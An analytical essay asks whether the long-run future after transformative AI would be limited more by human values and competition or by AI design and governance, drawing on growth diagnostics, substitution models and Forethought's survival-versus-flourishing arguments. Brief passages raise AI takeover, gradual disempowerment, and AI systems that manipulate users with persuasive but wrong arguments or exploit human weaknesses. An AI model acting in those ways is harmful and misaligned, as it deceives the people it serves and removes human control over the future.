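# What Would Limit Humanity's Long-Run Future After Transformative AI: Human Nature and Society, or Technical Design and Governance

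## What it means for one limit to be the binding one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people now do. A world with plenty of machine labour could still be cruel or wasteful, and philosophers and economists who take the prospect seriously disagree about what would then limit how well the distant future goes. Some think the main limit would be what people want, how they behave, and how their societies compete and organise. Others think it would be the goals that developers give to AI systems and the rules that govern their use. Both plausibly matter, but it is harder to say which would hold the future back more.

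Holden Karnofsky made the comparison with earlier revolutions in 2016. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) quote him in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, but they use a stricter definition, which requires machines that can, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Karnofsky's looser definition is enough for most arguments about the long run, since a society could change beyond recognition while people still did some of its work.

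Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, so a well-aligned system can serve a terrible goal if they intend one. Some writers use the word more broadly. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, speak of systems whose goals are compatible with human values. An AI aligned in that sense is already most of the way to a good future, so the broader definition settles much of the dispute that the narrower one leaves open.

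Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a set of values or a ruling group, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that "a state nobody can escape" is too narrow a definition, because rulers might be able to change their minds but never do so. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature locks in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that the term conflates a lasting power that forbids deviation with a decentralised competition that makes the "fittest"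 values the most common without anyone designing that outcome.

Without lock-in, the question would matter much less in the long run, because a limit that held humanity back in one century could give way in the next.

### Where the idea comes from

The sense of "binding constraint" that fits here comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) examined why standard packages of market reform had worked well in some countries and badly in others. Advisers kept giving governments long lists of things to fix, but the governments had the political support for only a few, and many items had little to do with what was holding the economy back. As Rodrik put it in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, not all constraints bind equally.

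Their method compares what a country would gain by relaxing each constraint in turn. Take an economy with many distortions, such as taxes, missing markets or weak property rights. Write τ_j for the size of distortion j, and u for the welfare of the average member of society. Then the effect of a small change in that distortion is

du/dτ_j = −λ_j + Σ_i λ_i · ∂(s_i − p_i)/∂τ_j

The number λ_j is the direct effect, meaning how much welfare a small cut in distortion j would add if nothing else reacted. The sum adds up the side effects. Every other activity i has a gap between its value to society (s_i) and its value to the private people who carry it out (p_i), and a change in j can widen or narrow that gap. Economists can seldom work out these side effects in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues recommend ranking the constraints by λ alone and starting with the largest. They reason that a large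 direct gain is the least likely to be cancelled by the side effects.

Carried over to the long-run future, the binding constraint is the limit whose relaxation, with everything else held fixed, would improve the outcome most.

The side-effects term shows why the condition "with everything else held fixed" matters. Suppose a country has a tariff on an industrial input and another on the finished product. Cutting the input tariff brings a direct gain, but it also makes the finished-goods industry more profitable, and that industry was already too large because of its own tariff. If the distortion from the finished-goods tariff is bad enough, cutting the input tariff leaves the country poorer. Something similar could happen with AI, because better alignment with everything else fixed includes better alignment to the wishes of whoever happens to be in charge.

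Comparing Brazil and El Salvador shows how the method works. Around the turn of the century, both countries had low savings, poorly schooled workforces and slow growth despite serious reforms. Someone working from a checklist would have recommended more saving and more schools for each. Hausmann and colleagues instead looked at how much people were willing to pay for whatever was scarce. Of the 16 Latin American countries they compared, Brazil had the highest real lending rate in October 2001, at 44.7 percent, and it had borrowed abroad about as much as lenders would allow. Its returns to schooling were also about the highest in the region. El Salvador had the lowest lending rate, at 6.2 percent, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. Investment there did not rise even when Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money. Brazil was therefore short of savings, while El Salvador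 was short of profitable ways to invest the savings it had.

A thing can be scarce without being the binding constraint. For example, humanity may well be short of wisdom, but that shortage may not be what limits its long-run future.

The binding limit can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for about a decade after fairly modest reforms, until its banks outgrew the officials who supervised them and the financial system collapsed. Its institutions had been weak all along, but growth made that weakness more harmful until it became the binding constraint. Similarly, alignment could be the binding constraint when AI systems first become powerful, and some human failing could replace it once engineers have dealt with alignment (or the other way round).

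The evidence development economists use, such as interest rates and wages, does not carry over, because wise collective choice has no market price and the future in question has not happened. In *Constraints to growth*, a newspaper column on development banks' use of the method, Mercer-Blackman objects that the method seldom yields priorities even when prices are available, because almost any issue looks like a major constraint in some context. That problem is worse for the long-run future, where a determined writer can make nearly anything look decisive. The only protection is to insist on comparing the limits. An argument that human values would spoil the future is incomplete until someone shows that fixing the design of AI instead would gain less.

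### Complements and substitutes

Whether a scarce input binds depends on whether something else can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, meaning that output needs both and more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and either can produce output alone.

A standard formula makes the difference concrete. Let H be human input and A be AI input, with equal shares:

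Y = (½·H^ρ + ½·A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

In this example, human input stays at 1 while AI input rises from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output rises from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. Further increases in AI input bring output closer to 2 but never reach it, because the AI term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, leaving 1/0.5. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and output rises from 1 to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or 30.25, and continues to grow without limit as AI input increases.

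| AI input (human input fixed at 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266.06 |

Once AI input has reached 100, the result of the growth diagnostics test depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, doubling the human input raises output from 1.98 to 3.92, while doubling the AI input raises it only to 1.99, so human input is the binding constraint. If σ is 2, doubling the human input raises output from 30.25 to 32.57, while doubling the AI input raises it to 57.32. Human input then matters little, and output would still be 25 without any people. In both cases the two inputs started at 1, where doubling either gives the same gain, and the difference emerged only as AI input grew.

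Growiec and colleagues use a function of this kind to combine human and machine thinking in a model of the whole economy. As long as AI is a tool that needs a person, human thinking stays the bottleneck and AI's share of income falls towards zero. Once AI can do every essential task, physical capital (mostly computing hardware and robots) replaces people as the constraint. If AI can do only some essential tasks alone, output rises much further during the transition, but even one essential task that only people can do is enough to hold it back eventually, just as before.

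Under their strict definition, transformative AI no longer needs people to produce goods, so people do not limit production. But a rich economy does not guarantee a good future. In the same model the gains flow to whoever owns the capital, and the policy analysis assumes that an AI takeover does not happen. Judging the future more broadly therefore requires a second version of the formula, in which Y stands for how good the outcome is and H for qualities such as judgement, concern for others and the ability to cooperate. Much of the dispute between the human view and the design view is about the elasticity in this second version.

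Weyl and colleagues treat the two inputs as complements. They write that alignment "is a two-sided problem", and that even a perfectly aligned system will do less good than it could, or serious harm, in a society whose courts, workplaces and democratic institutions are not ready for it. The case for treating the inputs as substitutes appears in a footnote to *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill (2025), written partly with Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it, which would make human virtue unnecessary.

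Someone who holds the human view can reply that someone has to choose which AI systems to build and let them act on their conclusions. That choice looks like the one essential task that remains. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it does remain, and for how long. Data might settle the elasticity for labour and machines, but they will not settle it here, because neither input has a natural unit when the product is a good future. The worked example shows what follows from each assumption but gives no reason to prefer either.

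### Survival against flourishing

In the best-known attempt to put numbers on limits to the long-run future, MacAskill divides the problem differently, into surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, and flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does. He measures value as a share of the best feasible future, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Multiplying the two gives roughly the expected value of the future.

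For illustration he takes an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best feasible one, figures he describes as close to his own views. Multiplying them gives an expected value of 8 percent of the best feasible future. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the surviving future without reducing the risk would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would achieve the same gain as eliminating the risk.

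The arithmetic is right, but the ratio is only as reliable as its inputs. His 10 percent rests on the claim that very good futures are a narrow target, and on doubts about moral convergence, the possible tendency of people or societies that reflect well to arrive at the same correct or ideal values and act on them. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, gives the ratio for other inputs. It falls to 1.9 with survival at 65 percent and flourishing at 50 percent, and rises to 9,801 with survival at 99 percent and flourishing at 1 percent. A reader who expects humanity to muddle through to a fairly good future therefore has little reason to give the ratio of 36 much weight.

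The ratio also depends on what counts as relaxing each limit by the same amount. It is 36 if we close one percent of each gap, and 8 if we add one percentage point to each quantity. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone who calls one limit the binding one has chosen a unit, often without noticing.

Holding the rest fixed can also mislead. In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell imagine two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent of the best. The badly run one has a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. On average, the risk is 20 percent and the future is worth 10 percent of the best. Now suppose somebody's work prevents a catastrophe. There is then a 95 percent chance that this is the badly run world, so the expected value of the future just saved is 1.9 percent of the best, about a fifth of the 10 percent average.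 The numbers are invented, but the direction seems plausible, because a world that would have had a catastrophe without that work probably has other things wrong with it.

Identifying the binding limit doesn't settle where to put the next year of work, because that limit may be nearly impossible to shift. MacAskill names tractability, how much progress a given effort produces, as the strongest argument against his own position, and he thinks it is probably lower for flourishing than for survival. According to the supplement, a single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules for outer space or rights for AI systems usually need regulation, often across borders, and some of them would run against the interests of people alive now. The long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and thinks carefully before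 making irreversible choices, would presumably need even more agreement.

Forethought estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. It guesses that the scale of flourishing work is around 100 times greater, which should make it a much higher priority. Yet Forethought claims only that flourishing is at least comparable in priority, which suggests that it does not rely heavily on its point estimates. Its researchers also recall that work on AI takeover looked hopeless to them a decade or so ago and no longer does. That is a fair point against confident pessimism, although they have a stake in the new field.

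Both survival and flourishing can depend on technical design as well as on human nature, so the 36 does not by itself support the human view. A technical failure of alignment is a design problem, and it could threaten survival by causing an AI takeover. An engineered pandemic also threatens survival, but somebody has to want to make one or be careless enough to let one out. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. It could happen without a sudden seizure of power, through ordinary commercial competition, with every system doing just what its buyer asked.

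Flourishing, too, involves both kinds of limit. If powerful people in the far future never bother to find out what would be best, that is a human limit. But Forethought also lists the choice of what AI should be aligned with, which concerns the goals developers give their systems. MacAskill's calculation doesn't divide the missing 90 percent between the two kinds.

### Telling human limits from design limits

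Human limits lie in people's psychology and behaviour, or in features of their societies that nobody designed, such as norms, rivalry and incentives. Design limits lie in the goals and safeguards that people deliberately build into AI systems, and in the formal rules and institutions they create to govern those systems.

Governance makes this division awkward. A law or treaty is designed, but people also draft it, vote on it, pay the inspectors and decide whether to obey it, so when it fails, the fault may be in the text or in the people. The remedy that Weyl and colleagues propose, "reverse alignment", shows the difficulty because it calls for redesigning institutions, norms, skills and governance frameworks. A legislature can write down institutions and governance frameworks, but not norms, and skills belong to individual people.

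A working rule, the repair test, can classify many cases. If a different AI system or formal rule would fix the outcome while people kept the same motives, habits and rivalries, the limit is one of design; otherwise it is human. A new rule may work by changing people's incentives, and often does, but it must not depend on people becoming better.

India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, is an easy case. It gives a biometric identity to more than 1.3 billion people and has helped hundreds of millions of them open bank accounts and receive payments directly. Weyl and colleagues also report that failed identity checks have denied food rations, pensions and welfare to some of the most vulnerable people. A more reliable check would get rations to the people entitled to them, and so would a rule requiring officials to accept another proof of identity when the machine fails. The limit here is one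 of design, because either fix would work without anyone becoming kinder or wiser.

The Dominican banking crisis is hard to classify. Everyone knew roughly that the fix was prudential standards, which restrict how much risk a bank may take. But some banks had political influence, and according to Hausmann and colleagues the banks as a group could block both legislation and action by a weak regulator. Then tourism stopped suddenly after September 11, 2001, a Ponzi scheme in the banking system came to light, and the state took on bank losses worth more than 20 percent of a year's national output. If the standards had been in force and the banks had obeyed them, most of the damage would have been avoided, which makes the limit one of design. But the standards had to get past the same bankers and politicians, and they had already failed to do so, which makes the limit look human. A defender of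 the design view could propose a further rule, such as one that protects the regulator from political pressure, but the banks would have had every reason to block that too.

The test gives no clear answer in cases like this, where a rule would work if enforced but the people concerned would not enforce it. Rivalry between companies or states produces many such cases. Nearly any harmful race would end if everyone kept to a suitable agreement, so if that were enough to make the limit one of design, almost no race would count as a human limit. It makes more sense to ask whether people with similar motives have adopted and enforced such a rule elsewhere. If they have, the failure looks like one of design. If everyone in that position blocks or ignores the rule, calling the limit a design problem explains very little.

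The test has two other weaknesses. When a better rule and better people would each have been enough alone, the test always credits the rule, so it undercounts human limits. It also works poorly over long periods, because rules change the people who live under them. A school system or a court can alter what the next generation thinks is normal, and then people have not stayed the same.

AI could make the hard cases harder by removing the need for willing officials. Forethought describes a dominant power that trains an AI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the police and the army. Suppose the AI enforces the constitution faithfully, but the constitution is bad. A different constitution would fix the outcome without any change in the people, which suggests that the limit is one of design, but the ruler chose this constitution and would choose it again. If other people helped draft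 it, a better procedure might have produced a better text, but if the ruler wrote it alone, fixing the outcome requires a different ruler.

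## Arguments that human values and motives are the limit

Even if engineers solve alignment in the narrow sense and everyone becomes rich, people might use that power for the wrong things, either because they never work out what is worth doing or because they do but don't care enough. This worry is the reason for MacAskill's figure of 10 percent for a surviving future, which he and Fin Moorhouse defend at length.

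### A small target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that a future most readers would gladly accept may be worth only a small share of what humanity could achieve. In this future, which they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and even animals suffer very little.

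A future has a 50 percent share of the best feasible future's value if it is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if its share is more than 50 percent. If common-sense utopia's share is 10 percent, then an 11 percent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than having common-sense utopia for certain. Most people would find that hard to believe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

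The historical argument is that serious moral error is normal. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid hierarchy. Prevailing moral beliefs supported these arrangements, which were not forced by scarcity, and often even the victims did not see the arrangements as wrong.

The present world also looks like a catastrophe from most moral standpoints. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and a socialist sees extreme inequality and alienated workers. Moorhouse and MacAskill put most weight on farm animals, tens of billions of which live in misery each year. That suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent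 centuries.

These standpoints contradict one another, but that doesn't weaken the argument much, because the world seems to fail badly whichever of them is correct. A bigger weakness is that the list doesn't measure how much value is lost through each failure, and wealth might fix some of the failures without any moral improvement.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for errors that people could still make in a world of abundance. People might own digital minds and treat them as mere software. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights and soon be outvoted by a population that can copy itself, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. Theories of wellbeing could also disagree far more than they do now. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values knowledge and friendship mostly agree today about how to help people, since health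 and money help people get all three. Once engineers can design minds from scratch, the first would fill the galaxy with blissful machines, and the second would think almost everything of value had been lost.

A single mistake can do this much damage if the good features of a society multiply rather than add. In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is one half, so the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent. Three quarters of these futures have a value below 0.034. Only one in a thousand reaches 0.48, which Moorhouse and MacAskill treat as the best feasible result in this model. The average future is worth about 6.5 percent of that.

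The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few simple variations show.

| How the five scores combine | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Averaged, not multiplied | 50% |
| Multiplied, independent, each between 0 and 1 | 3% |
| Multiplied, each between 0 and 1, but all five always equal | 17% |
| Multiplied, independent, each between 0.8 and 1 | 59% |

If societies that get one thing right tend to get the others right too, the expected value rises to as much as 17 percent. If abundance guarantees a decent score on everything, it rises to 59 percent, even though the scores still multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with an analogy to individual lives, in which chronic pain or severe depression can spoil an otherwise very good life. The analogy makes multiplication plausible, but the size of the loss also depends on how widely the scores would vary and whether they would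 rise and fall together, which the analogy can't establish.

### Which theories of value make the target small

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if few futures would be mostly great by its standards, say under 1 percent of those in which humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. They call all other theories "easygoing" and argue that nearly every plausible theory is fussy.

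The argument is clearest on theories where value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, such as total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's possible reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Spreading further would not be enough either, because the best uses of matter may produce far more value than almost any other use. In one survey cited as evidence, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet, and Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such surveys as preliminary.

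Proportional theories also imply that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to think that value levels off at some ceiling.

If the ceiling on value applies to the universe as a whole, the target stays small. The universe is so large that it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total value. A very short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so over the range that people can affect, value still grows roughly in proportion to resources.

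Suppose instead that the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how the theory combines good and bad. For example, let x units of good be worth x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and let x units of bad be worth −x/(x + 1). One world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad.

- Scoring good and bad separately gives the first world 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, and the second 5/6, or 0.83.
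- Subtracting the bad before scoring gives the first world 9/10, or 0.90, and leaves the second at 0.83.

Now let one unit be the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around a single star. On separate scoring, a civilisation can then easily be large enough, but almost any misery is too much. For example, a civilisation that filled every reachable star system with flourishing lives but allowed one star system's worth of misery would score below one half.

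Subtracting the bad from the good first gives an easygoing theory, under which a future can contain much misery and still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this theory hard to believe because it implies that a million galaxies of misery balanced exactly by a million galaxies of happiness would be no better than extinction, yet adding one utopia around one star would make the whole future mostly great.

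Someone unsure which theory is right has to weigh them somehow. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal credence to three utilitarian theories, which value common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The plain average is about 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia mostly great. They reject this method because it makes the weight of the proportional theory depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers learned around the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, a person averaging this way would have had to cut that theory's weight to less than a billionth. That seems absurd, but the alternatives have problems too, and Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion.

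This is probably the weakest point in the case for a small target. A reader who prefers the plain average, or who finds the easygoing theory less strange than they do, can think that common-sense utopia would capture most of the available value. Human failings would then reduce the future's value far less than the 10 percent figure suggests.

### Whether people would aim at it

People can hit even a tiny target if they aim well. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* addresses this objection by examining whether people would aim at the best futures in the same way.

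The most hopeful possibility is that most of the people with power converge morally. They would have to care about what is good, whatever that turned out to be. Someone who helps the poor, and would keep doing so even after learning that something else mattered more, lacks this motive. If reflection reliably produced this motive, even a global dictator might steer towards a mostly great future. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

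Today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people's values will converge. People with different values all favour health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any goal. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Some agreement is also conformity. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

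Past moral progress looks more promising, since attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have moved a long way in what most people now consider the right direction. But anyone raised with modern values would see history as a movement towards the truth, whether or not it was. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case the pressure towards them could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Forethought's best point is that groups that gained rights usually campaigned for themselves, through protests, strikes and persuasion. Chickens, people who don't exist yet and digital minds designed never to complain can't do that.

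Advanced AI could help people think. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that philosophy advances slowly because the human brain is poorly suited to it, and that a better mind might settle questions people have failed to answer for centuries. Forethought accepts that AI would remove many factual mistakes and errors of logic, but doubts that people would follow its moral advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that countless years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money elsewhere, but will still buy the present. Even a sound argument may fail to persuade if following it requires too much background knowledge, just as a Sumerian priest would struggle to see the importance of online privacy. These are analogies, and experiments on persuasion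 and deliberation can test the claim only over the short term.

Selfish wants tend to be satisfied sooner than altruistic ones, so wealth might make people more generous. Forethought tests this by looking at billionaires, who together own around $16 trillion. A 5 percent return would earn them $800 billion a year, but they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or 6 percent of that. Forethought calls this weak evidence, and one year's giving leaves out what they will give later or at death. Still, their selfish wants do not seem close to satisfied. Some selfish wants may never be, since a person could always want more years of bliss or more galaxies to own.

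The core of the pessimistic case is that people may not come to share the same values and act on them, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, the correct view may strike most people as alien. If believing it would automatically motivate them to act, they might avoid learning it, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If belief doesn't motivate, they could accept the truth and do nothing about it. If there are no objective moral truths, nothing would lead everyone to the same values. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of physical system produces them most efficiently, out of a vast range of possibilities.

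Both halves of the dilemma can be questioned. The first assumes that moral truth would be strange. If it turns out to be close to ordinary decency, much of the difficulty disappears. The second half, in which there are no objective moral truths, gives a good reason to expect disagreement. But it also means that the future can fall short only of what some particular person would want on reflection, so people who would want different things will disagree about how badly humanity has done.

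The view that human control is enough to protect the future faces a dilemma. Forethought argues that shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same detailed view. If people do converge, the cause will probably be something outside them, such as the strength of the arguments or what good experiences feel like. The same thing might then lead AI systems to the right values, which would make AI more of a substitute for human judgement than a complement to it.

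### Whether trade could rescue the outcome

Most people may not need to converge on the right view. Forethought considers a world in which only a small minority, perhaps as few as one in a million when weighted by power, reaches that view and acts on it. That minority could still get much of what it wants by trading with others.

People with different moral views could gain by trading, as collectors do. A passionate collector of Roman coins can end up owning most of the coins that show Julius Caesar, despite having a tiny fraction of the world's money, because the other owners care about them less. Similarly, if most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get almost everything it values. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay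 everyone else to treat those minds better, and might not have to pay much. AI could help by finding such deals and enforcing the contracts.

Trade works badly when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. There may be no galaxy that one side values much less than the other does, and no single use of matter that satisfies both. For example, two groups who worship rival gods cannot build one temple that pleases them both, though either could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist. How much the right view achieves then depends on how much its holders own before any trade. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists will be about one in a hundred of those whose wants grow in proportion to resources. On that rough guess, the holders of a correct view of this kind would start with at most about 1 percent of the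 relevant wealth.

Threats are more dangerous. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Bob loses even if he gives in and no animal suffers. Carrying out such threats with even a small share of the universe's resources may cancel most of the good in the rest, at least on theories that weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. The argument has a large gap here, because Forethought says that it hasn't studied the subject closely and that there is very little public writing on it, partly because publicity could encourage threats.

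Majorities can also block trades. They might ban goods that matter little to them but a great deal to a minority, or vote to show loyalty to their own group rather than for what is best. Concentrated power makes this worse because a handful of rulers is less likely than billions of people to include someone with the right view. People who still want ordinary comforts may trade away a claim on distant galaxies to get them. Once they are rich, their remaining wants may have no natural limit, and a minority will find those wants much harder to satisfy.

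By the repair test, some of these failures are limits of design and others are limits of human motives. Suppose a minority already has the right values, but threats and bans block trade. A rule that enforced contracts and prevented extortion would then fix the outcome without changing anyone's motives, so the limit would be one of design. Forethought concludes that if people could prevent destructive threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly great future only on the proportional theories. On those theories, even a perfect legal system would leave most resources with people who want the wrong things, so the limit would be human. Which limit applies therefore depends partly on an unsettled question in moral theory. Forethought also doubts that everyone would agree to a system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last, which brings back the problem of rules that people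 refuse to adopt.

Forethought expects self-interest to be worse at creating value in general than it has been at creating wealth, so it may matter whether people aim at the good. The world became richer as people pursued their own gain, though few were trying to make the whole world richer. Trade rewards a baker for feeding paying customers, but nothing similar rewards anyone for creating happy lives that bring the creator no benefit, and creating unhappy digital servants might be profitable.

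After weighing all this, MacAskill estimates the expected value of a surviving future at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, up from below 1 percent in his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. The estimate rose at least fivefold because of argument alone, so another good argument could presumably change it substantially again.

### Status, comfort and purpose

The people in the futures described so far might be perfectly happy and unaware that anything was missing. Other writers doubt they would be happy.

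AI can make almost everything plentiful except high social rank. Two neighbours cannot both outrank each other, however rich they become. Forethought gives the example of people competing to own more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Such contests could waste enormous resources, and they add to the competitive pressures that would exist even among people of good will. Nobody has shown how much human happiness would depend on rank once every material need was met, so the size of this limit is unknown.

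Adaptation to comfort has two opposite effects. People often believe that one more improvement would make life almost perfect, then get it and raise their expectations. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a similar habit makes utopia look closer than it is. Their inference is uncertain, because people who grow used to a wonderful life may stop noticing how good it is. The opposite effect seems more worrying, because future people could engineer themselves and their children to be content with mediocre lives, and then no one would complain about what they had lost.

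Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines the loss of purpose. A person whose job disappears can still raise children, exercise, study or cook for friends. But in a world where technology can do everything better, much of this also loses its practical point. A machine might raise children better, and a pill might replace exercise. Bostrom thinks such a life could still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities enjoyed for their own sake. People could also invent goals, as players do in games, or find real ones in traditions and in promises to one another. If he is right, people can mostly solve the problem of purpose, though they would have to value things other than being needed.

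Kelsey Piper is less reassured. Her essay "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" criticises futures in which AI goes well and output rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold, but most people have little to look forward to. She believes people could use the same technology to build a world they would be eager to live in, so the limit in her account is what people choose to do with it. However, people who dread an unfamiliar way of life may be poor judges of how it would feel to someone who grew up in it.

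Human judgement might also fail in a world with advanced AI. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI safety, compared people to machine-learning systems. Such systems often go wrong in situations unlike those they were trained on, and human values developed in a world without superhuman assistants. A helpful AI could give people power faster than their moral sense could adjust, or offer entertainment they could not resist. In searching for things its users would approve of, it could find arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Other AI systems might exploit the same weaknesses on purpose.

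Dai's problem starts with a human weakness, but it often counts as a design limit under the repair test, because an AI that introduced new powers slowly and avoided manipulative arguments might protect people without changing them. That protection works only while people want a cautious assistant. If they abandon it for one that flatters them, and would vote against any rule preventing the switch, the problem is again a human limit.

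### Whether technology could change human nature

All these arguments assume that human psychology stays roughly as it is, but advanced technology might change it. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that people should use technology this way. Human moral instincts evolved in small groups, where people could do limited harm and mostly dealt with those they knew. These instincts are poorly suited to dealing with distant strangers, future generations and weapons that can kill millions. Persson and Savulescu therefore proposed that, alongside ordinary moral education, there should be research into moral enhancement, the use of biomedical methods to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice.

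This is a strong reply to anyone who treats human nature as a permanent limit. A man who knows that envy is ruining his life and wishes he were free of it lacks only the means, so a safe treatment would remove the limit. The same goes for a society whose members sincerely want to care more about strangers but can't.

The reply is much weaker for people who are satisfied with their values. A ruler who enjoys domination will not volunteer to become kinder, and a parent may prefer a competitive child to a generous one. Persson and Savulescu recognised a version of this difficulty, that morally imperfect people would have to develop the enhancements and use them wisely. Making enhancement compulsory does not solve it, because someone with unenhanced values would still choose what to impose on everyone else.

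Enhancement also would not settle which values are correct. Forethought expects the ability to change oneself to drive people further apart, as some stay broadly human and others upload their minds and modify themselves into many different forms. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) offered the ship of Theseus as a possible starting point for thinking about the meaning of life after strong AI. The puzzle is about when a ship stops being the same ship as its owners replace the planks. People who redesign their own motives face a harder version, because each change alters the mind that chooses the next one, and an early mistake could make later mistakes look like improvements.

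Moral enhancement removes the limit set by human values and motives when people want to be better but cannot manage it. If they are content as they are, or wrong about what being better means, the limit becomes the values of whoever decides on the first changes. A rule that kept those changes small, voluntary and reversible would give people a chance to notice errors, but it would need support from people who have not yet changed.

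## Arguments that competition and incentives are the limit

People with good values could still end up with a future that none of them wanted if competition between them determines the outcome. A company that avoids layoffs out of kindness may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that disarms may lose territory. Several writers think that advanced AI would strengthen this pressure, and that the pressure would limit the long-run future even if engineers solved alignment and most people meant well.

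### Futures that nobody chooses

Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farming seems to have spread through this kind of competition. Farmers could get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers could, so their populations grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake. Assadi replies that nobody chose it, so it wasn't a mistake.

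Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes both compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

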